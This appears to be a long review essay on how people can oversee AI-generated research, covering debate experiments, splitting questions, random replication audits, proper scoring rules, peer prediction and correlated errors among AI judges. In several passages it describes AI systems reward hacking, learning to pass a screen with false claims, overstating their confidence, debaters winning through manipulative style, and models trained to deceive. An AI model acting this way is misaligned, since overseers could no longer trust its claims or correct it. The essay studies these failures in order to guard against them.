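In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) and *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), the debaters could read a story that the judge could not. They quoted passages to support their answers, and judges did better than with a single adviser. Earlier experiments with only one or two turns had found no significant benefit. When later researchers let judges see all the material, the gains were smaller or absent. This suggests that debate had helped partly by showing judges evidence they could not otherwise see. An overseer who already has the paper, the data and the code would gain less from that.

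*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) covers a case closer to disputed research, in which people judged factual claims about COVID-19. Reading a debate raised their accuracy by 6.9%, while hearing from one AI adviser lowered it slightly.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debates about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements, one true and one false. The judges chose between the statements before and after reading the debate.

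| Judge | Help | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One person | Single AI adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Several people, weighted vote | Debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

Debate made people more accurate, but their accuracy started below 50% because the researchers had arranged for about half of them to begin with a mistaken belief about the topic. The percentages for people judging alone imply a sample of 92, so their true accuracy after the debate could be anywhere from about 47% to 67%, and may have been no better than guessing. When panels of similar judges discussed their answers, those in the minority gave up a correct answer more often than a wrong one, although diverse panels showed the opposite pattern.

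Debaters can also win through style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about detective puzzles. Manipulative ways of arguing shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used them.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate works. A stronger model solved programming problems or visual puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Debate made the judge clearly more accurate in three of five model pairings, mostly because the judge approved fewer wrong solutions. It made no difference in the other two.

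In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Further rounds of rebuttal added nothing, so an overseer could get most of the benefit from one independent critique. But an overseer needs an answer key to find out whether the critic is better than the judge. Elasky and colleagues call it an untested hypothesis that the same mechanism works on fuzzier questions.

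Kenton and colleagues used debate in training by rewarding a critic for convincing the judge that a solution was wrong. The judge roughly maintained its accuracy for much longer than it did without the critic, and the model's own accuracy held steady instead of falling.

| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge who also read a critique | 74.7% |
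| Answer key | 77.3% |

Avoiding the decline matters more than the two-point gain, because in a field where answers can't be checked, a developer can't tell when accuracy peaks and so can't stop training then.

In early trials, critics wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limiting objections to at most 150 words fixed this but left less room for subtle ones. Google DeepMind's post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* presents this work as a step towards supervising fuzzy tasks. In such tasks, though, it would be much harder to detect critics winning with bad objections, because nobody could count how many of the rejected answers were right.

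*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) used questions on which neither the judge nor the debaters had access to a true answer, so the researchers could measure who persuaded the judge but not the judge's accuracy.

### Splitting the question

People can judge the parts of a claim separately. For the workshop, they might ask whether the assignment to groups was random, whether the calculation was right, whether too many people dropped out, whether the questionnaire measures prejudice, and whether the company resembles the one where managers want to use the workshop. The first two questions are easy to check. The last two are still fuzzy, but a specialist in questionnaires may judge the one about prejudice better than a generalist judges the whole study. Bowkis and colleagues agree that splitting helps if each part is easier to judge than the original question, but they consider it an open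 question whether this holds for AI safety research.

The overseer then has to combine the reviewers' answers. Suppose the claim needs all five parts to be sound, and reviewers correctly give each a 90% chance. The claim's chance of being sound is 59% if the parts fail independently, 90% if any problem would affect all five at once, and 50% if no two problems ever occur together. The overseer in the first section needed 75% before acting, so the decision depends on how the possible failures are related. Decomposition doesn't reveal this, even when reviewers assess every part perfectly, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing methods have no good way to handle it.

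Splitting a question can also lose the original question altogether. In one experiment, however, a method that used splitting improved human accuracy (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*). An AI model divided questions into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about, passed the rest to people and then combined the answers. Human accuracy rose by 10 percentage points on factual questions that required a search, by 18 on very difficult academic questions and by 25 on questions about long texts. Each figure comes from about 30 questions or fewer, because the researchers tried the method only where the model was least confident.

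There was no gain on three sets of questions about deception. Xu and colleagues think the model had divided up the subject matter of each conversation, so nobody was asked whether a speaker was being deceptive. An AI system could likewise divide the workshop study into sampling, averages and missing answers, and leave out whether employees had learned to give answers that looked good. According to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), researchers don't yet know which tasks can usefully be split, or how to make sure the original question still gets answered.

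Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's two most likely answers, with explanations. Human accuracy on the hardest questions rose from 28% to 38%, about the same as the model's. It rose by 17 percentage points on questions the model had answered correctly, but by only 5 on those it had got wrong. The smaller improvement could be due to chance, and it was on the questions where an overseer most needs human judgement.

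### Training on questions that have answers

The third approach tries to produce AI systems with trustworthy judgement on questions that people can't check. A developer trains a system on related questions with known answers, then relies on *generalisation*, the tendency of a skill learned on some tasks to carry over to others.

For example, a developer could train a model to predict questionnaire scores in hundreds of completed workshop studies. Suppose it does very well on studies it hasn't seen, and the developer then asks it whether a new workshop will reduce prejudice. If the questionnaires mostly measure which answers people think look good, the model has learned to predict that, and its test results would not reveal the problem. To find out how well the model predicts whether workshops reduce prejudice, the developer would need a better measure of prejudice, and the studies would have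 used one if it had been available.

Skills carry over between tasks that can be checked. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) reports that training a model on 1,700 programming tasks raised its scores on six other programming tests by 4.7 to 20.0 percentage points. Some of those tests required hours of work on a single project, unlike the training tasks.

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested whether training transfers to tasks without an answer key. They trained small language models on sets of 5,000 questions. Some runs used mathematics problems scored by an answer checker, and others used open-ended requests scored by a reward model, which is trained to predict which responses people prefer. An AI judge then compared each model's open-ended responses with those of GPT-4, an older model.

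| Training | Mathematics problems solved | Comparisons won on open-ended requests |
|---|---|---|
| None of this kind | 71.6% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics with an answer checker | 79.8% | 64.2% |
| Open-ended requests with a reward model | 79.2% | 79.4% |

Training on mathematics made the model much better at open-ended requests, but direct training on them improved it more. A similar model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions didn't close the gap, reaching only 65.0%. This is evidence against the hope that models can learn everything else from enough checkable tasks.

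Both conclusions depend on what "better" means. The test measured which response an AI judge preferred, not which was true, and a reward model trained on human preferences naturally does well on such a test. People can also judge ordinary conversation fairly well without a written rule. Bowkis and colleagues make the same point about writing, and argue that models' skill at it therefore doesn't show that they will do well on tasks where human judgement is systematically flawed. General ability hasn't reliably carried over to judging research either, since two of the strongest models scored near chance when they compared safety proposals in *TASTE*.

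### Whether research can correct its own oversight

Carlsmith's 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* is more hopeful. It distinguishes three kinds of research by how people evaluate them. People judge some work mainly by whether a number went up, such as a model's score on a test. In ordinary empirical science, they ask whether an experiment was well designed and whether a hypothesis fits the data. In what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, such as philosophy or long-range forecasting, they can only think and argue, because no result arrives in time to settle the matter.

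Much AI safety research is empirical in this sense. Researchers train a model in a certain way, observe its behaviour and test their explanation with another experiment. People have a good record of evaluating this kind of work in physics and biology because later experiments expose wrong ideas, even though individual reviewers make many mistakes. Experiments on AI models also run at computer speed, and researchers can examine and alter a model's internal workings far more freely than neuroscientists can a brain's. Carlsmith therefore expects AI agents to do this research reliably before they can do conceptual research.

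Those agents could then test the oversight methods. They could take recent string theory results that a model has not seen and find out whether physicists from other fields can use debate with the model to reach the right answer. They could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure whether a method helps people find them. They could also train a model on easy problems, test it on harder ones that people can still check, and use the result to predict how it will do on problems that people can't check. Carlsmith adds that companies have strong commercial reasons to solve the same difficulties in other fields, such as medicine.

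Bowkis and colleagues recommend similar experiments, including tests on questions that experts can answer and other people can't. The disagreement is about how far the results would apply to questions that are still open. People usually know the answer to a question because somebody found a way to check it, and there may be no known way to check the open ones. If debate works on string theory results that experts have already confirmed, that may be because one debater can point to a decisive calculation, whereas the argument over the prejudice questionnaire had none.

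Correction through later research can also be slow. The replications published in 2015 tested psychology findings from 2008, and SCORE's results of 2026 concern papers that were between eight and 17 years old. At that pace, a wrong idea about workshops can survive for a decade. Experiments on AI models are much faster, but only for behaviour that appears in the experiment. They don't settle how a system will act once it has real power over something important, and giving it that power is both the quickest way to find out and the most dangerous.

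Carlsmith accepts much of this, and warns that there may be no second attempt after a flawed safety assessment. Carlsmith also considers such an assessment partly conceptual research, because it requires combining many kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. Bowkis and colleagues expect shared errors to do the most harm at that step.

The stakes therefore affect how good an oversight method has to be. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* relies on debate only where a small number of mistakes is acceptable. A company that wrongly adopts the workshop loses some afternoons and can measure the results for itself, so it can reasonably use a method that is right 75% of the time. A developer deciding whether to release a possibly dangerous system needs a more reliable method.

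Researchers could test debate more realistically on noisy empirical claims by holding debates about studies while replications are still under way, then scoring the judges when the results arrive. None of the debate experiments described here did this. It would require data from new replications, and it would still not show whether judges can spot a faulty questionnaire.

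## Testing a random sample of claims and rewarding accuracy

An overseer who can pay for some new data can learn how often a particular system's claims hold up by testing some of them at random, rather than only the most important or most doubtful ones. The overseer needs that rate to judge how much to trust an approving review or an optimistic forecast.

### What a 73% screen is worth

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 claims, and the overseer has a screen that accepts 73% of the claims that would replicate and rejects 73% of those that wouldn't. (The human prediction markets were right 73% of the time overall, though they erred mostly on the optimistic side.)

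| Claims that would replicate | Accepted, would replicate | Accepted, would fail | Accepted claims that would replicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 365 | 135 | 73% |
| 20% | 146 | 216 | 40% |
| 5% | 37 | 257 | 12% |

The screen is equally good in every row. Acceptance multiplies a claim's odds of replicating by 2.7, so the odds after screening depend on the odds before it. For 75% of accepted claims to replicate, the level the overseer needed before acting, about 53% of all claims would have to replicate. Rejections are more reliable when fewer claims would replicate. In the second row, only 54 of the 638 rejected claims would have replicated.

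The overseer can't use the base rate from human papers for AI claims. SCORE's 49% comes from positive findings that people wrote up and journals chose to publish. An AI system might do better, or it might run fifty analyses for each claim and do much worse. *Estimating credibility of science claims* (Gordon, 2021) reports that even among human papers, researchers expected replication rates to differ between fields and to rise over time. An AI system's base rate could also differ between kinds of work, or change when its instructions change.

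### Random audits

In a random audit, the overseer numbers the claims, lets a random number generator pick 50, and pays independent teams to test each of them on new data. Suppose 25 replicate. The estimated rate is 50%, and the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) = 0.14

so the true rate is probably between 36% and 64%. Halving the margin takes four times as many replications. The 20 replications that the overseer could afford in the first section would give a margin of about 22 points. However, the margin hardly depends on how many claims the system produces. Fifty tests measure the success rate of 100,000 claims about as well as that of 1,000, so an audit remains affordable when the volume of research grows.

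If the overseer acts only on accepted claims, it is better to draw most of the sample from those. The overseer can then estimate their success rate directly from the tests, without assuming that the screen is right 73% of the time. A smaller sample of rejected claims would show how many good ones the screen rejects.

The replication rate still isn't the share of claims with real effects. Rearranging the formula from the section on human forecasts gives

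share with real effects = (replication rate − 0.025) / (power − 0.025)

With 90% power, an observed rate of 50% implies that about 54% of the claims have real effects, and the margin grows to about 16 points. But the power is uncertain. Holzmeister and colleagues chose sample sizes that gave 90% power to detect an effect two-thirds as large as the published one. If real effects were half as large as published, the power would be about 68%, and the same observed rate would imply that 72% of the claims have real effects.

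These calculations need a sample that stays random, which neither SCORE nor the cancer project had. If the overseer draws 50 claims, can't test ten of them, and finds that 20 of the other 40 replicate, the rate for all 50 could be anywhere from 40% to 60%, before allowing for sampling error. The overseer may test high-stakes claims more often, but must then weight each result by the inverse of its chance of selection, so that a claim with a 10% chance counts as ten claims and one with a 2% chance counts as fifty.

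An audit estimates how accurate the claims are overall, but it doesn't show which of the 950 untested claims are right. It can also easily miss rare problems. If 5% of the claims rest on invented data, an audit of 50 that always recognises invented data has a 92% chance of catching at least one case. Finding none would only rule out rates above about 6%, with 95% confidence.

### Paying for forecasts when few claims are tested

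Forecasts could help the overseer distinguish between the untested claims, but forecasters need a reason to be careful and honest. When outcomes are available, the usual solution is a *strictly proper scoring rule*, under which people get their best expected score only by reporting what they believe. One example is the Brier score, where lower scores are better. Someone who thinks the workshop study has a 70% chance of replicating expects a score of 0.21 from saying 70% and 0.30 from saying 100%. If the score were instead the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, they would expect 0.42 from saying 70% and 0.30 from saying 100%, so they would do better by exaggerating.

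SCORE's organisers expected about 250 replications for 3,000 papers, so forecasters, like the decision market's traders, had reason to ignore claims that seemed unlikely to be tested. Liu and colleagues describe the same remedy of dividing each payment by the claim's chance of selection. If every claim has a 5% chance, a share that would normally pay 1 token pays 20 if the claim is tested and nothing otherwise.

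When forecasts guide the choice of which claims to test, adding a random element also prevents manipulation. Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, imagine a manager who will hire whichever of two developers is likelier to finish a project on time. Market prices put developer A at 60% and developer B at 80%. An expert thinks the right figures are 70% and 80%, so only A's price needs correcting. If the expert raises it to 70%, the manager hires B, the market on A closes without paying, and the expert earns nothing. If the expert also pushes B's price below 70%, the manager hires A and the expert can expect to profit from having corrected A's price. A forecaster could similarly misreport probabilities to get a particular claim tested.

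Chen and colleagues prove that no payment rule makes honesty the single best policy unless every option has some chance of being selected. Suppose one forecaster gives a claim a 20% chance of replicating, another gives it 80%, and they agree about everything else. If nobody will ever test that claim, payments can't depend on its outcome, so both forecasters expect the same payment from any given report. The payments therefore can't make 20% the single best answer for one and 80% the single best answer for the other. According to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), forecasters don't need to know the exact chances of selection, as long as they trust that each option could be selected.

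If a claim has a one in 1,000 chance of being tested, payments for it must be multiplied by 1,000. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) warns of highly variable rewards and large worst-case losses for whoever pays them. Even if each claim has a 5% chance of being tested, someone who forecasts ten claims has about a 60% chance that none will be tested. The theory assumes that forecasters care only about their average payment, which is doubtful for people who might wait a year and receive nothing.

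Randomness has a further drawback in hiring, because the manager must sometimes pick the developer who looks worse. This matters less for replications, since replicating a randomly chosen claim still adds a result to the audit. An overseer with 50 replications could use 20 on the claims where a result would most affect a decision and draw the other 30 at random from the remaining 980. Each of the remaining claims would have about a 3% chance of being replicated, so the overseer would multiply payments on them by about 33.

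The overseer could avoid randomness by asking only for a recommendation. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows that a suitable payment rule can lead a single expert to recommend the best option honestly. But the overseer would not get honest probabilities for the other options.

Prizes can also undermine a good scoring rule. According to work reviewed in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026), a contest that pays only the winner encourages extreme forecasts, because a cautious forecaster rarely comes first. Replication Markets gave monthly prizes to the top performers in each batch of claims, so its participants may have had some reason to exaggerate. An AI system that forecasts its own claims, and gains whenever the overseer accepts one, also has a reason to overstate its confidence, whatever the scoring rule.

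### Scoring forecasts against other forecasts

*Peer prediction* rewards people based on how their answers compare with other people's, so nobody has to test the claims. In the simplest version, two reviewers each judge the workshop study and are rewarded if they agree. If each expects the other to read it carefully, each has a reason to do the same. But they would also always be rewarded if both approved everything.

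More elaborate versions are designed so that reviewers all earn the most when everyone is honest. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) proves that payments based only on the reviewers' reports can't guarantee this when reviewers can also see something easier to judge than quality. Students who grade one another's essays, for example, could all go by length or grammar. AI reviewers might do something similar without planning to, since several of them favour specific and conventional prose.

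Replication Markets used *surrogate scoring*, which replaces the missing outcome with an imperfect stand-in and corrects for the stand-in's errors. Suppose the stand-in is the 73% screen and a forecaster gives the workshop study a 70% chance. The Brier score would be 0.09 if the study replicates and 0.49 if it doesn't. When the screen accepts the study, the corrected score is

(0.73 × 0.09 − 0.27 × 0.49) / (1 − 0.27 − 0.27) = −0.14

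When the screen rejects the study, the two Brier scores swap places, giving 0.72. Neither result is very informative alone. But if the study would replicate, the screen accepts it 73% of the time, so the forecaster's expected score is 0.73 × (−0.14) + 0.27 × 0.72, or 0.09, the same as if the overseer had known the outcome.

The stand-in for the true answer usually comes from other forecasters, whose error rates are unknown. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, estimate these rates from patterns of agreement across many questions. They also need to know whether more than half of the claims are true, which a random audit could often settle. In their tests, the method ranked people much as scoring with the real answers did. Liu and colleagues could pay prizes every month instead of waiting a year for replications. They also found that forecasts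 weighted by surrogate scores correlated strongly with market prices, but this is weak support because the forecasts and prices could share the same mistakes.

The method depends on forecasters' mistakes being independent of the screen's. Suppose a forecaster copies the screen, saying 100% whenever the screen accepts a claim and 0% whenever it rejects one. The forecaster is wrong 27% of the time but always gets a surrogate score of −0.59. Lower scores are better, and someone who knew every outcome would average 0, so the copier would earn more.

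Shared mistakes also distort the estimated error rates. Two judges who are each right 73% of the time agree on about 61% of claims if their mistakes are independent. If they share mistakes and agree on 80%, a calculation that assumes independence would put their accuracy at 89%.

Correlated errors are a serious problem for panels of AI judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which were right 91% to 93% of the time when choosing the better of two answers. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges, even though they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had already found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Adding five weaker models to a panel of six leading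 ones raised its equivalent from 1.9 independent judges to 3.8, but the majority vote of the panel of three leading models was still more accurate (93.3% compared with 91.5%).

Peer prediction can still be useful when most participants are honest. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) scored each model's answer by how much it helped another model, the "expert", predict a third model's answer. They trained a model to deceive, then retrained it with these scores as the reward. It regained most of its lost accuracy, even though the expert was about sixty times smaller. In separate tests, an ordinary AI judge was worse than random guessing at recognising deception by models 5 to 20 times its size, while peer prediction worked even when the models were more than 100 times larger than the expert. The questions had known answers, which the researchers used only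 to measure accuracy. Their theorems cover deception by a single participant, but not collusion by a group.

If the overseer already has some trusted checks, Gao and colleagues recommend a simpler method. Reviewers receive a flat fee for most papers, but for a few chosen at random, their pay depends on agreement with the trusted result. Honest effort is then each reviewer's best choice, whatever the others do. Under conditions that existing peer-prediction methods meet, this method needs fewer trusted checks than combining those methods with spot checks.

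The reward for each match has to be high, though. Suppose careful reading takes $5 worth of effort and raises a reviewer's chance of matching the trusted result from 50% to 80%. If the overseer checks 5% of papers, the reward must be at least $333 to make careful reading worthwhile.

### When the system learns to pass the screen

So far, we have assumed that the screen's accuracy stays constant. But if a developer trains the AI system to get more claims accepted, the system can learn to produce better claims or false ones that the screen misses. The overseer can't always tell from the acceptance rate which it has learned.

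Suppose 20% of the claims would replicate at first, and the screen accepts 362 of 1,000. After training, it accepts 592. There are at least two possible explanations:

| | Claims that would replicate | False claims the screen accepts | Accepted claims that would replicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 27% | 40% |
| After training, if the research improved | 70% | 27% | 86% |
| After training, if the system learned the screen's weaknesses | 20% | 56% | 25% |

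Testing 20 randomly chosen accepted claims would probably distinguish the last two rows, since about 17 would replicate in one case and about five in the other. The screen's earlier accuracy can't distinguish them, because the overseer measured it on claims produced without any training to pass the screen. The last row is an example of reward hacking, which Kenton and colleagues saw in their mathematics experiment.

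The overseer therefore needs a fresh random sample after each round of training. Fifty replications before and fifty after would usually reveal a fall in the success rate of accepted claims from 73% to 40%. Reliably detecting a fall from 73% to 63% would take about 340 replications in each sample, so a gradual decline could continue for several rounds before anyone noticed.

Replications are also slow. If one takes a year, its results may describe a system the developer has already replaced. But experiments on AI models take much less time to repeat, so audits are more practical for them than for psychology experiments.

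Rewarding the system in training for claims that replicate would be safer than rewarding it for claims that pass the screen, but it could still learn to make trivial claims or to use a questionnaire that reliably gives the same misleading answer. The overseer should keep some audit results out of training and check whether the claims are still worth testing.

### What each check costs

Litvak reports that reviews by single AI models cost $0.004 to $0.40 a paper. The most expensive model caught 52 of the 100 planted errors, while one that cost less than half as much caught 60. The table also uses Gao and Xiao's median cost for reanalysis and the decision market's payments to traders, which came to about $200 per study, not counting the organisers' time. For new data, Grens reports in *Reproducibility Initiative Shrinks* that the cancer project had planned on $25,000 to $35,000 per study, but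 the cost came closer to $40,000.

| Check | Cost per claim | Cost for 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Review by one AI model | $0.004 to $0.40 | $4 to $400 |
| Review by a commercial AI tool | About $50 | About $50,000 |
| Reanalysis by AI agents | About $56 | About $56,000 |
| Human decision market | About $200 | About $200,000 |
| New laboratory data | About $40,000 | About $40 million |

The last figure is old and comes from an expensive field. An online experiment with 1,000 participants paid $2 each would cost $2,000 plus staff time. Even so, collecting new data will often cost more than all the other checks combined. An audit of 50 laboratory claims would cost about $2 million, so it makes little sense to save money by skipping AI review or reanalysis.

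The think tank IFP suggests deciding whether to fund a replication by considering the chance that it overturns the finding, the attention the study would otherwise receive, how much of that attention a failed replication would prevent, and the replication's cost compared with a new study. Each result from a random audit also improves the estimate of how accurate the untested claims are, a benefit this list leaves out. An audit may therefore be worth paying for even when few of the sampled claims matter individually.

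### Testing whether people understand the research

Replication shows whether a result recurs, but people may accept a result without understanding how the system produced it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes testing the people responsible for AI-assisted research at AI companies. Independent auditors would select a piece of work, such as an experiment, and question its team at short notice. The team would have to explain the design, the results and any failures without getting answers from an AI assistant. If the team failed the audit, the company would have to pause releases that depend on the work until the team had fixed the problem.

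Random selection helps here too. If the team would fail audits of 25% of its projects, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If it would fail audits of 5% of them, a 99% chance requires 90 audits.

A team could understand and explain every step of the workshop study and still have been misled by luck. The audits seem better suited to catching problems like the four missing training runs in the earlier honesty example, which someone who had followed the work would probably have noticed.

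Explanations from AI systems also need testing, because a clear explanation can be wrong. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) suggests checking whether scientists taught by the system can solve problems or predict observations they couldn't before. An overseer could give the explanation to a random half of the forecasters and see whether they predict the results of new experiments more accurately than the other half. This would again require new data.

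People won't have time to understand every result AI finds. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) proposes that papers state whether any human can explain an AI-found result, and that researchers concentrate on the findings whose failure would do the most damage. It lets them postpone understanding when a faster result would save many lives. Litvak wants a shared, continuously updated record of what each field knows, and Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem* warns that useful discoveries could otherwise be lost among more AI output than any institution can read.

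### Claims that nobody can test

An audit can't sample claims for which no replication is possible, and forecasters can't be paid for accuracy on them because there is no outcome to check their forecasts against. A system might claim, for example, that a television debate decided a particular election, that a school programme will raise earnings in thirty years, or that a new AI model would not misuse real power. If 300 of the 1,000 claims are untestable and half of the other 700 hold up, the share of all 1,000 that hold up could be anywhere from 35% to 65%.

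The overseer can sometimes test a related claim that can be checked. Researchers could apply the same method to many past elections, measure the school programme's effect after one year, or give the AI model pretend power in a sealed environment. Someone must then judge whether the result applies to the original claim, such as whether gains seen after one year last for thirty. Debate may clarify that judgement, but it can't show what the actual outcome would be.

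The overseer also needs more confidence when a false claim could do more damage. If acting on a false claim does 99 times as much harm as acting on a true one does good, the overseer needs to be more than 99% sure the claim is true. Approval by a screen that is 73% accurate would be enough only if the claim was already at least 97% likely to be true, and no audit could establish that for a claim nobody can test.
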